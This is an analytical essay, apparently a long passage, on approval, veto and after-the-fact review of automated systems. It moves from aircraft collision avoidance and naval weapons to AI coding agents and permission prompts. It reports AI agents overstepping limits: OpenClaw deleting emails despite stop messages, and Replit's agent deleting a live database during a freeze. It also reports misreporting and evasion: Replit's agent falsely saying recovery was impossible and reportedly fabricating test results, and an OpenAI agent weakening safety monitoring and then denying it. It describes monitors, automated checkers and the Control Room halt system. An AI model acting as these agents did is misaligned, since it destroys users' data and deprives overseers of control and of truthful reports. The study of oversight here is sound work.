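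In one case, a student in the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed maneuver. Auto GCAS rolled the F-16 upright and started the pull-up, and the student woke in time to pull harder. This is stronger evidence than most counts of prevented accidents, because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. A disoriented pilot might have recovered without the system, though the chance was small with so little time left.

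The Navy is following the Air Force in adopting automatic recovery. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes a similar system for older F/A-18s that gives visual and audible warnings and acts only if the pilot fails to respond. Fleet installation was due to begin in 2026. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the Navy has acknowledged that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. The Navy is also set to install Auto GCAS on the newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

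### Preventing unwanted recoveries

The designers of Auto GCAS put their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions," according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), even though the system was built to prevent collisions. A nuisance activation, such as a sudden 5 g pull during an attack run, could ruin the mission and teach the pilot to switch the system off. The computer therefore waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up. If the jet is still diving then, the pilot has probably not noticed the ground.

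*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the more detailed requirements. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refueling, when the jet is too slow, or when a component it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, select the level of protection or turn the system off. The system must notify the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, and record data on each one.

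The test team at first let the pilot override the system at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. According to an account published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, testing changed their minds by showing that a slight push on the stick in the wrong direction could send the jet below its minimum safe height. A disoriented pilot is likely to push the wrong way. An override should therefore require an action that the pilot is unlikely to make by accident.

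By the fall of 2010, testers had made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. That record is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the system avoiding unwanted recoveries and on its recoveries resembling what a pilot would do. The Navy used 16 flights over desert and mountains to look for false activations in its own system. The published tallies of saves don't include unwanted recoveries in service, so outsiders can't compare the two.

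### Why pilots can accept this and captains may not

TCAS and Auto GCAS react to distance, speed and height, which instruments can measure, and neither requires a judgment about anyone's intentions. The crew of the Vincennes had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was hostile, but TCAS gives the same order whether the other aircraft is an airliner or a fighter. Both systems are also limited in what they can do. TCAS orders a change in vertical speed, usually for less than a minute, and Auto GCAS makes a single maneuver lasting a few seconds.

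A false alarm from TCAS usually takes an aircraft a few hundred feet off its altitude, which the pilot can regain, whereas nobody can undo a missile hit. A climb can still take the aircraft toward a third one, and a hard maneuver can injure passengers, but the likely harm is so much smaller than that of a collision that pilots can obey TCAS without checking each order. A fixed priority between TCAS and the controller makes sense for the same reason. A navy that told its captains always to act on the computer's identification of a target would need far better evidence that the identifications were correct.

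Mandatory reports let controllers and regulators find out what happened, if the reports are accurate. Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aircraft if its pilot can't, had its first real emergency near Denver in December 2025, when it took over after the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they let it continue because of the mountains, cloud and ice, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026). An automated radio message led Good Morning America to report at first that the pilot was incapacitated. The equipment had measured the cabin pressure but not the pilots' condition, and a message limited to the pressure and the planned landing would have given controllers the information they needed.

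## AI software agents under veto and after-the-fact reporting

AI agents can take many more kinds of action than TCAS or Auto GCAS. A coding agent can rewrite files, run commands, install software and send data to other computers, choosing each step as it goes. Office agents do similar work with email, calendars and web forms. Nobody can list every action these agents might take, so the companies that sell them let users choose how closely to supervise them.

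### How users supervise an agent

Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, offers most of the possible arrangements for supervising an agent. In manual mode it displays a command, such as one that deletes a folder, and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Users can write rules that always allow some commands and forbid others. They can also turn the prompts off, then either watch the agent and interrupt it if they dislike what it does, or review the finished work.

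| What the user does | Arrangement | If the user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a prompt before each action | Approval | The agent waits |
| Writes a rule allowing a class of actions | Veto while the user is watching, otherwise act-then-report | Matching actions go ahead |
| Writes a rule forbidding a class of actions | None of the three, since the agent has no authority to act | The rule still blocks them |
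| Turns prompts off and watches, ready to interrupt | Veto | Everything goes ahead |
| Reviews the finished work | Act-then-report | Everything goes ahead |

An interrupt button gives a weaker veto than a UNODIR message. The frigate captain announced the torpedo attack 20 minutes beforehand, but an agent with approval prompts turned off normally starts a command without waiting for objections. If the command finishes in a tenth of a second, the user can stop only later actions.

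Reviewing finished work can also combine approval before some actions take effect with review of others afterwards. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who started an agent at 10 p.m., left it running until 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that takes effect only when someone accepts it. The engineer's team therefore kept approval over the code, but it could only review the agent's seven hours of commands afterwards. If one of those commands had posted a password on a public site, rejecting the pull request would not have made the password secret again.

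### Why users stop approving each action

An agent that keeps asking for permission saves its user little time. One programmer told Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 percent and attributed the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

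Most commands are harmless, so even careful users will have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic therefore tested whether users reject dangerous commands, in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a study environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

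Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check. An engineer working on a live system would probably catch more than 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, but one who caught three times that share would still miss more than half.

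Claude Code users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts, rejecting 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans appear less often and describe the whole task, so they give the user more to think about. The rejection rate is good evidence that users read plans, but not that they notice dangerous steps, because some rejections are presumably matters of taste and people in the experiment by He and colleagues readily trusted plausible plans that were wrong.

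Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts in their settings. By June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any code in a language such as Python. Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python script can delete files or contact other computers. Someone who wrote one months ago may believe they still approve the risky commands, a mistake similar to the one the tactical director made near Karbala. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off.

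### Approvals and interruptions as users gain experience

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they use it more. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about 10 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a set of unofficial notes on the study. A turn is the work the agent does before handing control back to the user.

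Experienced users trust the agent more and also interrupt it more, and the two changes fit a move from approval to veto. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. Without prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop it. The Decoder played down the change, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often." The interruption rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only four percentage points, and about 91 percent of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption. The figures don't show how many of those turns should have been interrupted.

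Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that Claude Code is only one product. Anthropic also cautions that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting to suit their preferences. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

The median turn lasted 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Programmers let an agent run that long largely so they can do something else, and even Mackworth's volunteers, who had nothing else to do, were paying less attention within 45 minutes.

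### What programmers say they do

The October 2026 study by Salerno and colleagues asked programmers and other software practitioners directly. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| What they said they do | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
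| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result when it has finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits before it starts | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |

Most people evidently combine approval, veto and later review, and vary the mix by task. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 56 percent would never let an agent have full administrative control of a computer. They were more relaxed when the agent could only read files or worked in an isolated environment. A deadline could override these precautions, as when one interviewee with three hours to deliver something reported reading none of the code and only testing that it worked before shipping it.

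Nearly half of the respondents believed that they read requests carefully, yet Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands. The two groups were in different situations, but respondents were also rating their own diligence, which people tend to overrate, and Salerno and colleagues did not watch anyone work. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

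One programmer interviewed had rejected several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, after which it stopped asking but carried on with the task. The programmer couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. A captain ordered not to fire a missile at an aircraft would understand that the gun was also forbidden, but an agent may treat a refusal as ruling out one command while leaving the goal in place. Coding agents often look for another route on purpose, since they would be of little use if every refusal ended the job.

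Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Having participants write their own rules in advance, a possible way to reduce the number of decisions, blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or review by another model. When offered standing rules, participants mostly chose "ask," which postponed the decision until the agent was running. They then approved most of the overreaching actions.

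### Another model gives the approval

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started by default in auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because users can review them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. The second model checks everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

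The check has two steps, starting with a fast yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again with more careful reasoning. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't affect the decision. After a block, the agent normally looks for a safer method. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back manual approval.

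Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and the second step reduced that to 0.4 percent. But the full process missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorized. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorize overwriting the project's shared history.

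In the experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those. Adding an equally diligent human reviewer after the check would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, Anthropic had not assigned users to the two modes at random, and another model graded the harm.

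Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its own automated check blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 percent of chats are interrupted at least once. With such checks, users who keep watching can veto actions, while everyone else reviews them afterward. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### An inbox in February 2026

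Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and not to act until she told it to, but it began deleting them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced Yue's post and described her screenshot of the exchange. She asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands throughout, including one meant to repeat until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it.

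Accounts of the damage vary. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. One of the commands in the screenshot refers to putting messages in the trash, and Yue may have been able to recover them from there.

The agent had stopped waiting for Yue's approval before she tried to veto its actions. She attributed this to compaction, in which a program shortens a long conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can handle. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she believed this had removed the instruction to wait. Nobody has published an independent analysis confirming her explanation, but it fits what happened. The agent had earned Yue's trust by doing well on a small test inbox,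 according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. If her explanation is right, that inbox was too small for this failure to occur.

Claude Code's permission prompts are part of the program, so the agent can't run a command until the user answers. Yue's requirement was a sentence in the conversation, so it worked only as long as the model had it in context and followed it. Her stop messages had a similar weakness, because they went to the same program that was deleting the emails. The public accounts don't establish whether the messages waited in a queue or reached the model and had no effect.

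OpenClaw (2026) soon expanded the list of phrases that halt the agent. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that," which match two of Yue's messages word for word. With that version, her message at 6:01 should have stopped the agent. Her message at 6:02, "Stop don't do anything," might still have failed. A phrase counts only when it makes up the whole message, and this one is not among the examples in the release notes. Someone watching their email disappear is unlikely to remember an exact phrase.

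### A production database in July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software executives, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025). It also wrote that it had run unauthorized commands and violated instructions not to proceed without human approval.

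Lemkin had never given the agent act-then-report authority. He had instructed it to get approval, but only the instruction stood in its way, because it still had the access it needed to delete the data. After the deletion, he was in the position of a supervisor who learns of an action afterwards. Such a supervisor needs to know what happened and what can still be repaired, and the agent's report was false about what could be repaired.

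The agent told Lemkin that it could not restore the database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces posts in which he wrote that this was wrong and that "the rollback did work." The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation said a rollback also reverses database changes, so he could have checked the claim sooner. If Lemkin had accepted the report, he might have started rebuilding recoverable data, or made recovery harder by continuing to work.

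Other information from the agent was unreliable too. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and produced fake data. Its admission of fault deserves similar caution, as does its explanation, repeated in many news stories, that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. A language model can produce a plausible account of an error without having any record of what caused it. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database, but he had no comparable way to confirm the agent's explanation.

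Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable." Over the following weekend, the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. This separation, like the interlock the Yugiri's gun needed, is more dependable than wording the freeze more strongly, because an agent working in a development copy can't delete the live data even if it ignores its instructions.

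In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied having done so.

### Thirty-five seconds to halt

Yue's stop messages depended on the agent's cooperation. In November 2026, OpenAI described a way to stop its research models without their cooperation. According to *Control Room*, a central system tracks the models' work across the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

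An agent has to request new output from its model for each step. When a monitor flags a job, it sends the job's identification number to OpenAI's Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the computer running the model checks whether the job still has permission and, if not, refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, attributes the delay to a cache, which stores earlier permissions that a job can keep using for a short time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until Control Room is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research work, while the company's public services have separate arrangements for shutting a model down.

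The monitoring models can raise an alarm or pause a job without human involvement, depending on the risk. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, adds that training takes place without internet access and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Thirty-five seconds is more than three-quarters of a median Claude Code turn, so at that pace an agent could finish most of an ordinary piece of work before the halt took effect. The number of further actions is roughly

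N = k(d + h)/s

where k is the number of agents, s is the time each one takes per action, d is the time needed to notice the problem and decide to stop, and h is the delay in halting. With illustrative values of one action every 5 seconds and an instant decision, a single agent takes seven more actions in 35 seconds and a group of 100 takes 700. If noticing and deciding take a minute, the figures rise to 19 and 1,900. In that case, making the halt immediate would prevent little more than a third of the actions, because most of the delay comes before the order.

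A single action may do great damage. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computer cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A halt that took 35 seconds would probably have come too late, and stopping an agent from producing new output doesn't by itself stop a command already running on another computer. OpenAI's monitors, like the Gettysburg's staff, may be able to prevent the next action but not the one that alerted them.

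### How an agent differs from a captain

A programmer using Claude Code's manual mode may make dozens or hundreds of security decisions in a day, by Anthropic's estimate, whereas a warship's captain may never have to decide whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft. If one request in 2,000 is dangerous and a programmer answers 200 a day, a dangerous one will arrive about every 10 working days. A programmer who catches 13.6 percent of them will stop one about every 74 working days and let through about six in between. All these inputs except the catch rate are illustrative, but they show why a programmer can approve commands for months without learning much about how well the approval works.

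Naval orders can get lost as well. The watch that took over on the Gettysburg shortly before the shootdown did not know that the IFF set had been failing. But a captain who has been told to ask before firing will not normally forget that order in the middle of an engagement. An agent's instructions may be part of a conversation that the program has to shorten, and if Yue was right, her agent lost the sentence that limited its authority but kept the task. Nothing alerted her to the change until emails began to disappear.

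Supervisors at sea also depend on reports from the people they supervise, as Admiral Less did when the Vincennes reported an F-14. But investigators could later check the crew's statements against the ship's computer tapes, which the crew had not written. A user who asks an AI agent what it did, whether the tests passed and what can be undone may get all three answers from the agent whose work is in question. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that reducing supervision postpones checking, often leaving it to someone less able to prevent harm.

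Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, for clear descriptions of controls. Of the 63, 37 clearly described records of what an agent had done, but only six made clear where someone could step in before an action. Four described a check sufficiently independent of the agent, and two explained how to recover from a mistake. The researchers chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish. But a user deciding whether to let an agent run overnight must rely mostly on published descriptions.

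## When acting before a human answers is justified

The case for letting a machine or a subordinate act first depends partly on how much harm waiting would do. Nobody was in a hurry when Replit's agent deleted a live database, so making it wait for approval would have done Lemkin no harm. On USS Gravely, a few seconds of waiting could have led to the loss of the ship. The case also depends on how much harm a mistaken action would do, and on how often the trigger, such as a hostile label on a screen or a predicted collision, is a false alarm.

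| Case | Time to decide | Harm from waiting | Harm from a wrong action | Can anyone undo it? | How well the trigger separates threats from harmless events | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes | Possible attack on the cruiser | 290 deaths | No | Badly; every aircraft from Iran got the label "assumed enemy" | An admiral agreed, and the ship shot down an airliner |
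| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Possible hit on the battery | 2 deaths | No | Badly; a jet coming in to land could meet the criteria | The crew fired at a friendly jet |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds | Possible ballistic missile strike | 1 death | No | Usually well | The battery fired after an order meant only to ready it |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | About 1 minute | Possible hit on the cruiser or carrier | One jet lost, another nearly hit | No | Badly that night, because IFF was failing | The admiral's staff never used their veto |
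| Phalanx on USS Gravely, 2024 | About 5 seconds | A hit on the ship | Stray rounds, or a friendly aircraft lost | No | Well, if nothing friendly is approaching | The gun destroyed the missile |
| TCAS | About 35 seconds | Midair collision | A few hundred feet of altitude, occasionally injuries | Usually | Well | It works if both crews obey; at Überlingen one didn't |
| Auto GCAS | Under 4 seconds | Loss of the pilot and the jet | An interrupted maneuver | Usually | Very well | It has saved at least 15 aircraft |
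| Replit's agent, 2025 | No deadline | None | Loss of live data | Yes, as it turned out | There was no threat to detect | The agent deleted the database during a freeze |

Short deadlines don't explain which cases went badly. TCAS gives pilots far less time than Rogers had, and Auto GCAS gives them almost none, but both have reliable triggers, and their false alarms usually do little harm. Success rates can't be estimated from the table, because investigators write long reports about disasters, while successes, such as a ship correctly shooting down a drone, leave little public record.

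### A threshold for acting first

Suppose a trigger has just gone off. Let q be the chance that the threat is real. Let B be the loss that acting at once would avert and that waiting for a human answer would not. Let C be the loss from acting when the threat isn't real. On average, acting first gains qB and costs (1 − q)C, so it is worth doing only if

qB > (1 − q)C

which rearranges to

q > C/(B + C)

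Only the ratio of C to B matters:

| Harm from a wrong action, compared with the loss averted | Act first only if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| One hundredth as bad | 1% |
| One tenth as bad | 9% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Ten times as bad | 91% |
| A hundred times as bad | 99% |

B includes only the loss that waiting would cause, not everything the threat could destroy. If a person can answer in time, B is zero and the threshold rises to 100 percent, so no detector is good enough to justify acting first. This alone makes the Replit deletion unjustified. The same reasoning counts against an early shot at the Tornado, because B was much smaller at the start of the Patriot crew's minute than at the end.

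The formula assumes that a human would stop every wrong action. If people would stop only a share h of them, acting first adds hC to the cost of a false alarm, and the threshold becomes

q > hC/(B + hC)

When a wrong action is ten times as bad as the loss averted, the threshold for acting first stays at 91 percent with a perfect supervisor. It falls to about 58 percent with a supervisor who catches 13.6 percent of mistakes, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. Poor supervision therefore strengthens the argument for automation without making the automation safer. Before accepting that argument, a designer should find out whether better training or displays would help the supervisor catch more mistakes.

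A more serious difficulty is that B and C must be measured in a common unit. A captain is responsible for the crew and may give their lives more weight than those of strangers on an airliner, who never agreed to that weighting. Auto GCAS largely avoids the problem because the pilot who would suffer from an unnecessary recovery is the same person a correct one saves.

### How base rates change q

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if real threats are rare. Take one that catches 99 percent of threats and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless tracks, and show it 100,000 tracks:

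| Share of tracks that are hostile | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | About 25 | About 1,000 | 2% |

The detector is the same in every row. The last row uses the Defense Science Board's ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in Iraq in 2003. If a wrong shot is as bad as a missed threat, automatic fire easily passes the test in the first row and fails it badly in the last two. A navy that tests its software against a simulated mass attack will therefore measure a much higher q than the same software will have on a quiet patrol near an air route.

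The label "assumed enemy" on the Vincennes was worse than any detector in the table. The crew applied it to every aircraft coming from Iran, harmless or not, so it added no information beyond where the aircraft had taken off.

Patriot's software was far better than the imaginary detector, but its reliability depended on which threat it reported. Of the 11 targets that American batteries engaged in 2003, the software labeled ten as ballistic missiles, and nine of those were. It labeled the eleventh, the Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile. At a q of 90 percent, firing first at ballistic missiles was justified unless killing a friendly crew was more than nine times as bad as letting a missile through. The war produced no evidence that the anti-radiation label was as reliable. Eleven engagements are too few for precise rates, but they are enough to show that a crew shouldn't rely on one figure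 for the whole system.

### Knight Capital and the cost of repetition

Automated trading easily passes the test for a single order, because a good price may disappear in a fraction of a second and one bad trade costs little. But Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million in 2012 because its software repeated a small mistake millions of times.

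The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before a change due on August 1, a technician copied new software to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker on the new type of order activated it. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted how many shares the code had already traded, without retesting the code. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders to exchanges after it had filled the customers' original orders.

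Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. These unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the account holding them would have passed the $2 million limit Knight had set within the first second, but no software enforced the limit.

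Knight's staff had chances to step in. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, the system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior employees saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff had no instructions about when to disconnect the router, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running the old code too.

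Knight could not have run its business if a person had to approve every order, and the loss doesn't justify requiring it. Knight's mistake was to treat C as the cost of one bad order. When a machine repeats an action, C has to include the cost of every repetition until someone or something stops it. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. An automatic stop is also a machine acting before a human answers, and it easily passes the test because a false alarm only delays some customers' orders. Knight already had such a stop for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

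### Isolating a computer, closing a hospital network and striking back

Defenders of computer networks also face opponents who move faster than people can confer. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average "breakout time", from an attacker's first access to their move to another system, was 29 minutes for criminal attacks in 2025, 65 percent faster than in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. Nobody can confer in 27 seconds, but an analyst who is awake and watching can often answer within 29 minutes, so B depends heavily on whether anyone is on duty.

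Microsoft sells software that cuts a suspicious computer off from the network without asking anyone. In a case Microsoft describes at QNET, a direct-selling company, the software isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert. It spent 102 of those seconds correlating evidence. That would have been too slow for the fastest attack CrowdStrike recorded but very quick compared with the average, although the two companies start timing at slightly different moments.

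The software isolates a computer only when its confidence passes a threshold, which Microsoft says it sets to maintain 99 percent precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so it estimates q directly, unlike the 99 percent detection rate in the base-rate example. At that level, isolating first is worthwhile unless a wrong isolation is more than 99 times as bad as the damage a correct one prevents. A wrong isolation is usually far less harmful than that, because an employee loses access for a while, and Microsoft limits how long the isolation lasts and lets security staff lift it at any time. The precision figure is Microsoft's own, and a company that is attacked less often than Microsoft's average customer could see a lower one.

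Attackers can also create false alarms on purpose. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Enriquez simulated hostile activity in a test network, and Microsoft's automatic defenses disabled all 18 user accounts, including the local administrator's. Precision measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to how the defense will perform against an opponent who wants to trigger it. The harm also grew from one locked account to a whole network that nobody could manage. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but recommends leaving the automatic response on, and it lets customers exclude chosen accounts and devices. Enriquez also describes a real incident in 2025, in which security staff mistook their own software's containment measures for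 a spreading attack and declared an emergency. The software had acted first, but its report hadn't reached them in a form they understood.

Shutting down a hospital's network is a much harder decision. On October 26, 2026, during a cyberattack, the University of New Mexico Health System told employees to switch off and unplug all desktop computers. It sent ambulances to other hospitals for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day (Greig, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, 2026). It also canceled appointments at more than 30 clinics (SecurityWeek, *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*, 2026). The system runs the state's only Level 1 trauma center, the kind equipped for the most severe injuries, so while ambulances were being diverted, they had no equivalent hospital in New Mexico for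 badly injured patients.

*University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (Greig, 2026) reported that all the hospital system's facilities were working again by Wednesday. Officials said the attack had reached end-user devices but not the core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). The shutdown may have protected the servers, or it may have been broader than necessary. Earlier that month, Parkview Health, which serves Indiana and Ohio, disabled its network after noticing suspicious activity, according to DysruptionHub's *Suspected cyber incident blocks Parkview Health patient portal in Indiana and Ohio* (2026).

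| Response | Harm if it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | What q has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one computer | An employee can't work for a while | Yes, at any time | Whether that computer is compromised |
| Shut down a hospital network | Diverted ambulances, postponed surgery | The systems, yes; delayed emergency care, no | Whether the attack will reach systems that patients depend on |
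| Strike back at the attacker's computer | Damage to a machine that may belong to another victim | Often not | Whether the machine belongs to the attacker |

An alert that is 99 percent reliable about one laptop may be a poor guide to whether an attack will spread through a hospital, and a worse one to who is behind it. Attackers commonly work through computers they have taken over, so if the defender strikes back, C could include the failure of another hospital's equipment. B is small if the defender has already cut the connection, because striking back would then avert little additional loss.

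Software should isolate single computers without asking first, provided it can't isolate hundreds in a row or lock out the people who would have to reverse its actions. Someone who knows which patients depend on which systems should decide whether to isolate the whole network, and the automatic isolations give that person time to decide. People should also make any decision to strike back at the attacker.

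### Whether a veto counts as human control

The threshold test treats a human answer as one more way to reduce errors. Some critics of autonomous weapons, however, think the law requires a human judgment before each attack, no matter how good the machine is. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), has argued for this view. When Army Technology asked about an American plan for automatic aiming in ground vehicles, Sharkey said that if the weapon chose the target and a person could only veto it, "I would not call it meaningful human control."

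Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, draws on psychology to argue against short veto windows. People under time pressure rely on fast, automatic thinking, so they suppress doubt, invent intentions to fit a story, believe what a computer suggests and ignore missing evidence. A short veto window leaves them no time to reason more slowly and carefully. Sharkey also argues that a veto reverses a presumption in the laws of war that protects civilians, since the attack goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it.

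Sharkey also rejects having a computer choose a target for a person to approve, citing an experiment by Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. Sharkey argues that a person must deliberate about the target before starting an attack, or at least choose from several targets with enough time to consider each.

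The Vincennes shootdown supports Sharkey's account of how people think, and the "assumed enemy" label reversed the presumption as he describes. But people chose that target and fired the missiles, so it isn't a clear example of people failing to veto a machine's decision. The Patriot shootdowns, which Sharkey blames on the short time allowed for a veto, aren't clear examples either, since a crew chose to fire at the Tornado.

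Applied literally, Sharkey's remedy would also bar a gun like the Gravely's from firing on its own at a missile, which has nobody aboard to protect. The objection to a veto is much more persuasive when the target could be a person or an aircraft and the defender could have waited.

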